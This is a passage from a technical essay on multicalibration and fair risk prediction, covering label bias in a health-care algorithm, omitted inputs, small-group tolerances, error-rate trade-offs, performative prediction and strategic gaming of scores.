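This arithmetic gives the exponent of 3 for one property and 5 for all three, so with all three, halving the tolerance takes 32 times as much data. Predicting the variance alone does not solve this. If one type of person always has outcome 1 and another always has outcome 2, the variance is 0 within each type but 1/4 when the types are pooled in equal numbers. A predictor that reports only the variance therefore cannot be calibrated for each type and for the two together.

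Small groups need a lot of data because they need a tight tolerance. With the earlier tolerance of 0.002, which allows an error of 0.1 in a group of 2%, 1/ε³ is 125 million. Much of that data is wasted, because the same tolerance also limits the error to about 0.002 in groups that cover nearly everyone. When the definition measures error relative to the group's size, known upper and lower bounds contain a factor of 1/γ, as Hansen and colleagues note, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. A 2% minimum then takes about 50 times as much data as a guarantee for the whole population. In the medical survey, a group at their 0.5% limit has about 55 people, and the algorithm must still divide them by score.

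All the lower bounds are for worst-case populations. Real data may be easier, and constant factors could make the totals much larger or smaller.

### Does accuracy suffer?

In theory, multicalibration should not make predictions less accurate, because each repair lowers the average squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the protection can come with little loss of usefulness. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the builder must accept a more complex model.

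In practice, repair can reduce accuracy because data are finite, and records reserved for repair can't be used to train the original model. On the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the neural network's lowest worst-group error by reserving 40% of the training records for repair, and its highest accuracy, about two percentage points better, by reserving 10%. The medical survey is a more extreme case. After repair, all six models had the same accuracy, 83.5%, and the same worst-group error, probably because the selected setting gave every record to the repair and none to the original model. About 17% of people in this dataset have the outcome, according to Tax and colleagues, so predicting "no" for everybody would be right 83% of the time. The repaired models had a moderate worst-group error but were barely more accurate than that.

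Meta's results suggest that this is avoidable with enough data and an early-stopping rule. They do not show whether a hospital or a small lender with 10,000 records could avoid it.

### If good models pass anyway

Hansen and colleagues believe that ordinary models are already more multicalibrated than people have thought, and theory partly supports them. If a large neural network minimises its loss perfectly, it is multicalibrated for every test that a network of some smaller size can compute. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, who ask whether repair is worth the data it uses, point out that the proof does not identify that size, so a builder cannot use the theorem to certify a model for a particular class of tests. Real training also does not reach the perfect minimum that the theorem assumes.

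The experiments support a narrower version of the objection, that repair is probably not worth the trouble for a small tabular dataset with a well-calibrated model and a dozen named groups. Repair is easier to justify when the dataset is large, the model is poorly calibrated or nobody can list the groups in advance. The audit is needed in either case. Hansen and colleagues advise trying isotonic regression first and then checking whether the worst-group error is below a chosen threshold.

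Nobody in these experiments was trying to get a bad predictor past the audit. Ordinary training tends to remove errors an auditor could find, because removing them lowers the loss. A builder who profits from an error has no reason to let training remove it, so the low worst-group errors of honestly trained models are no evidence about that builder's model.

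## What can still go wrong when every test is passed?

A predictor can pass tests that cover every group anyone cares about and still serve people badly. The tests compare its scores with recorded outcomes and use only recorded inputs, and those records may measure the wrong thing or leave something out. The tests also allow errors up to a tolerance, and passing them does not determine what anyone should do with the scores.

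### The wrong outcome

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the largest of these tools, using its inputs and scores and the eventual outcomes for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who score above the 97th percentile qualify for the programme automatically. The hospital refers those above the 55th to their own doctors, who consider whether to enrol them.

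The algorithm does not use race. It predicts each patient's medical costs for the following year, and its predictions are about equally good for both groups.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who checks calibration by race would find little wrong, but at the score that triggers automatic enrolment, black patients have 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some of them from getting care, and that distrust and discrimination also contribute.

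More tests would not help. Put illness h and cost y on a common scale from 0 to 1. For any test c that depends only on the person,

E[c · (h − p)] = E[c · (h − y)] + E[c · (y − p)].

The auditor can hold the last term within the tolerance. The term before it, the gap between illness and cost, does not contain p, so no repair to the predictor can change it. Even a perfect predictor of cost would reproduce the whole gap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, distinguishing bias in the training data from bias that the analysis adds and addressing only the second.

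To measure the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation uses patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so a real algorithm would probably raise the share less. The team therefore also trained new predictors on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The predictor trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the one trained on cost.

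Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions in each band would have raised their share to 26.9%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*.

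The direct remedy is a better label, but one may not exist. Corbett-Davies and Goel, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only arrests and convictions, and heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can lead to more arrests for the same conduct. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Arrests for violent crime seem less distorted, because the racial mix of the people arrested matches that of the offenders victims report.

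Errors in the inputs are easier to handle than errors in the outcome. If police arrest black drug sellers more often than white ones, a count of past arrests overstates black defendants' risk. As long as the outcome is recorded accurately, a calibration test within each race reveals this error, and recalibration removes it.

### Inputs left out

In Dwork and colleagues' definition of outcome indistinguishability, both the predictor and the tests use only a stored description of each person. Even a class containing every possible test on that description can miss whatever the builder left out of it.

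A lender can exploit this gap by redlining. In the hypothetical example below, which follows Corbett-Davies and Goel's assumptions, black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood repay at the same rate, but more black applicants live in North. Each neighbourhood has 1,000 applicants, and a bank that wants to refuse black applicants scores everyone by neighbourhood alone.

| Neighbourhood | Income | Applicants | Repayment rate | Score by neighbourhood |
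|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Steady | 400 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| North | Irregular | 600 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| South | Steady | 800 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| South | Irregular | 200 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The scores exactly match the repayment rate in each neighbourhood, so every test based on neighbourhood, race and score has a discrepancy of zero. Suppose the bank gains 3 on each repaid loan and loses 7 on each default, so its cut-off is 0.7. It lends to everyone in South and nobody in North, and so rejects 400 steady earners in North who would repay at a rate of 0.9. An auditor with income data could test this group. It makes up 20% of all applicants and its scores are too low by 0.3, so the discrepancy is 0.06.

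The bank's prejudice lowers its profit. Lending to all of South earns 800 × 3 − 200 × 7 = 1,000, while lending to steady earners in both neighbourhoods would earn 1,080 × 3 − 120 × 7 = 2,400. A lender that cares only about profit would therefore collect the income data if it cost less than the extra profit. But builders also omit inputs out of inexperience or good intentions. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime, so a risk score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools for this reason.

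A builder can also favour a group by blurring its scores. If the average risk of white defendants is below the detention threshold, giving all of them that average ensures that none is detained. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* points out that an outsider cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model had noisy inputs or somebody added the noise.

The remedy is to give the auditor more informative features, including any that the builder had but did not use. A few key features often supply most of the predictive power, so the auditor may not need all of them. Choosing the groups well also helps. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) gives a method for finding a small collection of groups on which multicalibration leads to accurate scores, under stated conditions. The method learns these groups from the recorded features, so it could not recover a feature that nobody recorded,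 such as income.

Sometimes the missing input is group membership, and the auditor has to guess it from other data. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) proves that the error on the true group is at most the error on the guessed group plus a term no larger than the share of people whose membership was guessed wrongly. If the guesses are wrong for 4% of the population, the extra term is at most 0.04, but for a group that makes up only 5% of the population, a term of 0.04 allows an average error of 0.8 within the group.

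### Small groups under a tolerance

The same arithmetic applies whenever the tolerance is an average over the whole population, as in the earlier example of a group of 2%.

| Group's share of population | Largest average error that passes at a tolerance of 0.005 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 1 |

Among a million loan applicants, a predictor could give a score of 0.4 to 10,000 people who repay at a rate of 0.9 and still pass every test. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would refuse them all. Testing each score within the group separately wouldn't help, because each test would cover no more people than the group does. A builder who gains by refusing the group has a reason to put all the allowed error on it, whereas an honest builder has no particular reason to do so.

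Weighting by size weakens the guarantee for improbable groups. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) notes that it should weaken because the sample contains few of their members. Twenty records from a group are too few to estimate its outcome rate reliably to within 0.05.

This predictor would fail under the relative tolerance that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use if the minimum group size were 1% or less. But a group just under the minimum would still get no protection, and the predictor could give any score at all to a fraction of each group. At a tolerance of 0.05, that is 500 of the 10,000 applicants. An auditor can at least make such gaps visible by reporting each group's size and calibration error. Detommaso and colleagues report separate calibration errors for groups of questions to language models.

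Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. If 3% of a group has a disease and everyone in it gets a score of 0.01, the error is only 0.02, but the scores predict only a third as many cases as occur. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes a remedy that La Cava and colleagues proposed in 2023, which divides each error by the score. An error of 0.02 then becomes 2 at a score of 0.01 and 0.04 at a score of 0.5. Adding a small constant to the score before dividing keeps scores near zero from dominating the result.

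### Who bears the errors

Even a perfect risk score doesn't determine the decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a defendant with a 20% chance of committing a violent crime if released. A court could detain this person, release them, or release them with support. A detention cut-off of 25% means that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, and the data can't show whether that trade-off is right. A policymaker might also set a higher cut-off for single parents, because detaining them does more harm.

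Error rates can also differ between groups. In the hypothetical example below, groups J and K have 1,000 defendants each, every score equals the person's true risk, and a court detains everyone with a score above 0.45.

| | Group J | Group K |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a score of 0.6 | 500 | 250 |
| Defendants with a score of 0.2 | 500 | 750 |
| Would reoffend if released | 400 | 300 |
| Detained, among those who would not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
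| Released, among those who would reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

No test can fault these scores. Yet a person in J who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be detained as such a person in K. The cause is the difference in base rates, the shares of each group that would reoffend. Let b be the base rate, v the share of detained people who would reoffend, and t the share of would-be reoffenders whom the court detains. Counting the detained people who would not reoffend gives

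false positive rate = t · b/(1 − b) · (1 − v)/v.

If two groups have the same v and the same t but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless v is 1, meaning the court makes no wrongful detentions. In the example v is 0.6 in both groups, so t and the false positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and two other papers with a related result about the scores themselves. Outside degenerate cases, calibrated scores cannot have the same average in the two groups both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not.

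Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates are the wrong goal. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If both groups start with a cut-off of 25%, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to lower it to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. They argue that this can hurt both groups, since white defendants face needless detention and black communities may suffer more crime.

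Equal error rates are also easy to game. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates of black defendants by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together, which lowered the false positive rate because fewer people scored above the cut-off. By the time the rates were equal, the estimates were barely better than guessing. Prosecutors could lower the false positive rate by charging many low-risk people with minor offences and releasing them before trial, since this adds people to the denominator but not the numerator.

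*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that calibrated scores can sometimes give equal error rates at a single cut-off, and works out exactly when. In the example, the builder could give a score of 0.49 to K's high-risk people and about 94 of its low-risk people, and a score of 0.28 to J's low-risk people and 125 of its high-risk people. The scores would be calibrated within each group, and in both groups the court would detain 25% of those who would not reoffend and release 44% of those who would. But the detained would include about 94 people whose true risk is 0.2, and a test that can pick out those 125 high-risk people in J would have a discrepancy of 0.02. Equal error rates are therefore compatible here with calibration on the two groups, but not with multicalibration on a richer class that includes this test.

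### Predicting for a better world

The base rates may result from unfair treatment. *From the Real Towards the Ideal* (Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum, 2023) asks whether a predictor can be multicalibrated for a better world, in which each person's probability has been corrected. That world has no outcomes to train on, and the true probabilities in the real world are unknown.

One workable correction raises the average of a disadvantaged group B to that of group A. If the averages are 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, each probability p in B becomes 1/3 + (2/3)p, so 0.1 becomes 0.4 and 0.7 becomes 0.8. The builder needs only the two averages, which it can estimate from real outcomes. It can then change a random third of the failures in B to successes and run an ordinary multicalibration algorithm on the relabelled data.

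Adding 0.2 to the true probability of everyone in B, with a ceiling of 1, does not work. If everyone's true probability is 0.5, the average corrected score is 0.7. If half the group is certain to succeed and the other half certain to fail, the corrected scores are 1 and 0.2, and their average is 0.6. When no two people have the same description, the records look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which average to aim for.

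Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum prove that a correction can be learned if and only if it gives nearly the same result, on average, whether outcomes are uncertain or fixed in advance. Equalising the average score among people who succeed fails this condition because, if outcomes are fixed in advance, everyone who succeeds had a success probability of 1, so there is nothing to equalise.

Under the theorem, people still have to choose the correction. For the health-care algorithm, someone would have to know how far costs understate illness among black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure this because they had health records, but a builder with those records could train on illness directly. Corrected scores also no longer predict outcomes under current conditions. A lender that used them would approve applicants from B with a score of 0.6 who currently repay at a rate of 0.4, and would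 lose money on them unless their circumstances changed too.

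## What happens when predictions change the outcomes?

The guarantees so far assume that the scores don't affect outcomes. This is often false, because scores decide who gets help. American states use early-warning systems that estimate each student's chance of graduating, so that schools can direct resources to those at high risk of not graduating. Suppose 100 students have a score of 0.3, the school gives them tutors, and 60 of them graduate. The scores are 0.3 below the observed graduation rate, though they may have been right about what would have happened without tutors. If they were, withdrawing the tutors would make the scores look accurate. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe this as a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering people towards better ones.

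Economists noticed long before computer scientists that predictions can change outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Others are self-negating, as when a traffic service predicts a clear road and so many drivers switch to it that it becomes congested.

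In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a forecast can still come true when publishing it affects the outcome, if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, a forecast of 0 cannot be above the outcome it causes, and a forecast of 1 cannot be below it, so the two must be equal at some forecast. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the proof gives no efficient way to find that forecast.

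### Stability and optimality

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced performative prediction, a framework in which the data depend on which predictor is in use. Let L(h, f) be the average loss of predictor h on the data that people generate when f is in use. Two different conditions could make f the best choice.

- f is performatively stable if L(f, f) ≤ L(h, f) for every h in the benchmark class. No rival does better on the data that f produced.
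- f is performatively optimal if L(f, f) ≤ L(h, h) for every h in the class. No rival would do better on the data that the rival itself would produce.

In a hypothetical school, all students are alike. The school places students with a score below 0.5 in a remedial track, where 10% graduate, and the rest in the standard track, where 70% do.

| Forecast for everyone | Track | Graduation rate | Squared error |
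|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Remedial | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | Standard | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 are both perfectly calibrated and performatively stable. A school that starts with a forecast of 0.4 sees 10% of its students graduate, retrains its model to predict 0.1 and stays there. If it starts at 0.6, it ends at 0.7. Only the forecast of 0.1 is performatively optimal for squared error, because it places students in the remedial track, where outcomes are easier to predict.

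Retraining can also approach a stable forecast gradually. Suppose the graduation rate is 0.4 + 0.5p when the forecast is p. A school that starts at 0.4 and retrains every year will then forecast 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, approaching 0.8, where the forecast equals the rate. Each round halves the remaining distance because the rate moves by half as much as the forecast. The 2020 framework includes a more general result, that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

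Decisions based on cut-offs break the last condition, because a tiny change in a score can decide whether a student gets help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin's public schools in which the likelihood of graduating jumps at such a cut-off. When outcomes jump like this, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster who retrains on the latest data will alternate between forecasting 0 and 1 forever.

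### Predicting the result of each decision

Kim and Perdomo avoid the feedback loop by having the predictor estimate p(x, d), the probability that person x will have the outcome if the decision is d. A school would have two scores for each student, one with a tutor and one without. Because the scores already include the effect of the decision, anyone with a loss function can use them to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss for each student.

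Kim and Perdomo give an example that closely resembles the four cells, with a decision in place of the second attribute. There are two types of student and two support programmes, and students graduate at a rate of 0.6 if the programme suits their type and 0.4 if it does not. A user who wants as many graduates as possible should match programmes to types, and a user who wants as few as possible should do the opposite. A school is unlikely to have the second aim, but two rival campaigns that forecast turnout could easily have opposed aims. A predictor with the right four probabilities lets both users choose the best programme for their aim. If the school assigns programmes at random, a regression that leaves out the interaction between type and programme predicts 0.5 for everyone, as in the four cells, so it helps neither user choose.

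The true response to each decision may be too complicated to learn, so Kim and Perdomo use outcome indistinguishability again. They keep the two conditions from the proof of ordinary omniprediction, one for the benchmark rules and one for the rules that the predictor recommends. But each rule h is now evaluated on the outcomes it would cause, which the simulation draws with probability p(x, h(x)). If both conditions hold at tolerance ε, the recommended rule is performatively optimal to within 2ε for every loss function in the family. Kim and Perdomo call such a predictor a performative omnipredictor.

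An efficient performative omnipredictor exists for any family of bounded loss functions and any benchmark class whose functions are easy to compute, even if the true response is hard to compute. The repair algorithm works much as before, except that each repair changes only the probabilities for the decisions that the failing rule makes. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are k possible decisions, it stops after at most k/ε² repairs. A careless implementation would grow exponentially, much like a predictor that must pass query tests, because each recommended rule compares the scores for all k decisions, so each repair could require k runs of the previous predictor. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by computing all k scores in one pass.

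### What the optimality result requires

The decisions in the training data must have been random. If a school assigns two programmes by coin toss, any rule will agree with the toss for about half the students. The average loss among those students estimates what the rule's loss would be if the school adopted it, so one trial can evaluate every rule without deploying any of them. By Kim and Perdomo's bound, about 64,000 records are enough to estimate the losses of a million rules under ten loss functions, each to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Trying the million rules one at a time on 400 students each would take 400 million students. Estimating the losses of the recommended rules takes more data, because those rules change with each repair. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the number of trial records needed grows as 1/ε⁴.

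The builder can assign decisions with unequal probabilities but must know those probabilities, and every person must have some chance of receiving each decision. Learning from ordinary records, where staff chose the decisions for their own reasons, was an open problem when Kim and Perdomo wrote. Random assignment can also be hard to defend, because a school has to withhold tutors from some students it believes need them.

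The result has other conditions too.

- The decision may change the outcome but not the person's features. A tutor can affect whether a student graduates but not the student's past test scores. The result therefore excludes people who change their data to get a better score, the subject of the next section.
- There must be a finite number of decisions. The bounds grow with that number.
- Outcomes are yes or no. Kim and Perdomo consider this a simplification that further technical work could remove.
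- Each person's outcome depends only on their own features and decision. If tutors have less time for each student as more students qualify, p(x, d) cannot describe the effect.

The mix of people may change for outside reasons, such as families moving between districts. If the builder lists possible reweightings of the population in advance and adds them to the tests, the predictor remains near-optimal for each one, provided that each type of student still responds to each decision as before. The builder needs more data if types that were rare in the training data become common.

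Full multicalibration is hard to extend to predictions that change outcomes, because the best decision depends on the scores for all decisions together and the auditor would have to group people by the whole list of scores. With ten score levels, two decisions produce 100 groups and six produce a million. Kim and Perdomo instead combine multiaccuracy with a condition that checks calibration only among people who receive the same recommended decision. This is enough for every bounded loss function that depends only on the decision and the outcome, but finding a violation may still take time exponential in the number of decisions.

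### Forecasts that pass however people respond

Many forecasts influence people in ways nobody has listed as decisions. A teacher may expect less of a student with a low score, and the student may give up. Perdomo therefore lets the outcome depend in any way on the published number itself. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated if it passes the usual tests on the outcomes that occur after its forecasts have influenced people. Perdomo proves that a builder can always achieve this, even without knowing how people respond and even if the response jumps at a cut-off. Outcomes may be any numbers in a bounded range, but features must again be fixed.

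The proof uses online multicalibration algorithms, which forecast one case at a time. They keep their total error on every test small, even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than that adversary.

1. Run the online algorithm on n people in turn. Before each person arrives, the algorithm fixes a rule that turns features into a forecast. The builder publishes the forecast, waits for the outcome and gives it to the algorithm.
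2. Save all n rules.
3. For each new person, pick one of the saved rules at random and publish its forecast.

The online guarantee covers the errors recorded in step 1, each measured on an outcome that occurred in response to the rule then in use. The final predictor's error on a test is therefore close to the average recorded error, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n. For 1,000 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, Perdomo's bound gives a tolerance of 0.05 with 95% probability after about 780,000 people.

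One suitable algorithm, K29, is a form of defensive forecasting, the idea behind the text and rainfall forecasts described earlier. For a new person and a possible forecast p, it computes S(p), the sum of all past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases that resemble this person with this forecast. If S(1) is at least 0, it forecasts 1. If S(0) is at most 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which S(p) = 0. In each case (y − p) · S(p) cannot be positive, whatever the outcome y, so the new error never reinforces the old ones and the total grows only as √n. The search needs S to be continuous, so the guarantee covers tests that change continuously with the forecast.

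K29 can pass a weak class of tests with very uninformative forecasts. If the only test is the constant one, every past case counts equally, and S is the sum of past errors. The algorithm then forecasts 1 whenever past outcomes exceed past forecasts in total, and 0 whenever they fall short. The average forecast ends up close to the average outcome, although every individual forecast is 0 or 1.

### Calibrated and uninformative

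A larger class of tests does not solve the problem when forecasts affect outcomes. In Perdomo's counterexample there are no features, and the outcome occurs at a rate of p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Every fixed forecast is therefore wrong by exactly 0.01. Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin for each person and publishes either 0.5 or 0.5001. The outcome rates are 0.51 and 0.4901, so the errors nearly cancel. A test c has a discrepancy of

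0.005 · [c(0.5) − c(0.5001)],

which is close to 0 if c varies smoothly, and gets closer as the two forecasts do.

| Forecast | Outcome rate | Largest discrepancy on any test | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 or 0.5001, at random | 0.50 | 0.01, and near 0 if the test is smooth | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The random mixture passes every smooth test almost perfectly, but its squared error is 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin. No single forecast in this example has an error above 0.2501, and forecasting 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass every row of the table, even though the outcome happens to 1% of people in one row and 99% in another.

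Someone who looks only at the data from the mixture has no reason to change the mixture. Half of the people in that data had the outcome, so a forecast of 0 would have had a squared error of 0.5, twice the mixture's. Forecasting 0 does better only after the forecaster adopts it and the outcome rate falls to 0.01. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the change in loss into learning and steering. Learning is the change on the present data, here a rise of 0.25. Steering is the further change caused by the new forecast's effect on the data, here a fall of 0.49. They compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

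Perdomo proves that performative multicalibration leads to stability for yes/no outcomes and squared error. If the tests include p − 1/2 and h(x) − 1/2 for every benchmark rule h, a predictor that passes them at tolerance ε is performatively stable to within 2ε. The tests compare the forecast only with the outcomes that followed it, so they don't show what another forecast would have caused. Kim and Perdomo, by contrast, get optimality because they test a model of the outcomes under each possible decision, including decisions that nobody is currently making.

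Their method would find the better forecasts in the counterexample. Assigning the forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 at random, as three possible decisions, would produce outcome rates of about 0.01, 0.51 and 0.99. A user who cares only about squared error would choose 0 or 1, and one who wants the outcome to occur would choose 1. The stability result needs no such experiment, which makes it much easier to achieve but also explains why a stable model can perform so poorly. Kim and Perdomo cite a 2021 proof that a stable model's loss can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal one's.

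### Ordinary training tends towards stability

Work in 2026 has made stability easier to reach but no closer to optimality. Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret algorithm leads to a stable mixture of models. An algorithm has no regret if the average loss of its models, each measured on the data that model produced, ends up no higher than the average loss of the best single model on all of that data. This is almost the definition of stability for a forecaster who picks one of those models at random. The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond and allows predictions to change features as well as outcomes. It also covers several forecasters acting at once, and populations that react to the whole history of models.

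Randomising helps in the example without a stable forecast. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1. One who starts at 0 and retrains on all the data so far forecasts 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, then settles around 1/2. About half of the outcomes are then 1, and no single forecast does noticeably better on that data than a random choice among the recent forecasts.

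Farina and Perdomo conclude that common methods such as gradient descent are naturally stabilising and prevent runaway feedback loops. This is useful for a school that retrains its model every year, but stability alone is not enough, because the hypothetical school that forecast 0.1 for everyone was also stable.

The randomness is hard to avoid. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, even when the data respond only slightly more strongly than the retraining theorem allows. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Noarov and Roth removed the randomness from multicalibrated predictors in the static setting, partly because randomness complicates audits and later decisions, but their result does not cover every performative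 setting. If the gap in Perdomo's counterexample were 0.3 instead of 0.01, every fixed forecast would be wrong by 0.3. The random mixture would still pass the smooth tests. However, 80% of people with a forecast of 0.5 would have the outcome, compared with 20% of those with 0.5001, so anyone who could tell these forecasts apart could predict far better than the forecaster.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) extends the approach to conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes that should contain the real one with a chosen probability. It assumes that the data change only by a limited amount when the predictor changes and that a stable predictor exists, neither of which Perdomo's conversion requires.

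### When a forecaster can make its forecasts true

Self-fulfilling forecasts allow a kind of subgroup gaming that no test on forecasts and outcomes can detect. Suppose the school with two tracks has two groups of 1,000 students, A and B, and the groups are alike. The forecaster gives everyone in A a score of 0.7 and everyone in B a score of 0.1. The school puts A in the standard track, where 700 graduate, and B in the remedial track, where 100 do. The scores are exactly right in every subgroup, so the predictor is multicalibrated for any class of tests. But if B had also been given scores of 0.7 and put in the standard track, 600 more of its students would have graduated.

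The predictor would still pass if the auditor had query access. The auditor could request the score of a student in B as if the student were in A, and would see it rise from 0.1 to 0.7. That ought to raise suspicion, but the recorded outcomes match the lower score, and the forecaster could cite them as evidence that group membership predicts graduation.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If the school's old model underrated B, retraining on the results would confirm the low scores. A builder who minimised squared error after deployment would do still more damage, because putting A in the remedial track as well reduces the average error from 0.15 to 0.09. Whether a performatively optimal model serves students well therefore depends on the loss function. If the loss is 1 for each student who does not graduate, the optimal choice is to put everyone in the standard track.

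The harm also depends on how much a forecast can change outcomes. A weather forecast, for example, does not affect whether it rains. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review performative power, a measure of how much a platform can steer people through its predictions, and discuss its possible use in antitrust investigations.

An auditor who suspects a self-fulfilling forecast needs evidence about the outcomes of decisions that the forecaster did not recommend. If the school placed 100 randomly chosen students from B in the standard track, about 70 would graduate, compared with the 10 that their scores predict. If teachers also saw the scores and expected less of students with low ones, randomising the track would not be enough, and the school would have to hide or randomise the scores themselves.

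## What happens when people change their data to get a better score?

Kim and Perdomo's optimality guarantee holds only if people's recorded features stay the same. But loan applicants who know how a lender scores them can open or close accounts before they apply.

### Gaming and improving

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule and each person then decides whether to change their data. Changing features x to x′ has a cost c(x, x′). If approval is worth 1, people the rule would reject change their data only if some approved x′ has a cost below 1. The decision-maker wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it has to anticipate these changes when choosing the rule.

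"Strategic Classification" opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a predictor that uses it could be calibrated for every number of books. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Some organisations keep their rules secret to prevent people from gaming them. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

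*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) describes a distinction in this literature between gaming, such as cheating in an exam, which leaves a person's qualifications unchanged, and improving, such as studying hard, which raises them. Gaming is not always wrong. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of activists who reword their posts to get past automated moderation tools.

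### Two score bands

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in two equal bands. The upper band scores 0.8 and the lower band 0.4, and these scores equal the bands' repayment rates. As in the redlining example, the lender gains 3 on each repaid loan and loses 7 on each default, so it lends only to people with scores above 0.7. Half of the lower band, 250 people, then change their records to match the upper band's.

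| What happens | Movers' repayment rate | Upper band's score | Upper band's repayment rate | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 500 |
| Movers only raise their scores | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | −250 |
| Movers improve somewhat | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 250 |
| Movers improve fully | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 750 |

In the second row, the upper band has 750 people, of whom 400 + 100 = 500 repay. Going by the scores, the lender should make a profit of 750, but it loses 250. The predictor has not changed, and on the original records it still passes every test based on the score.

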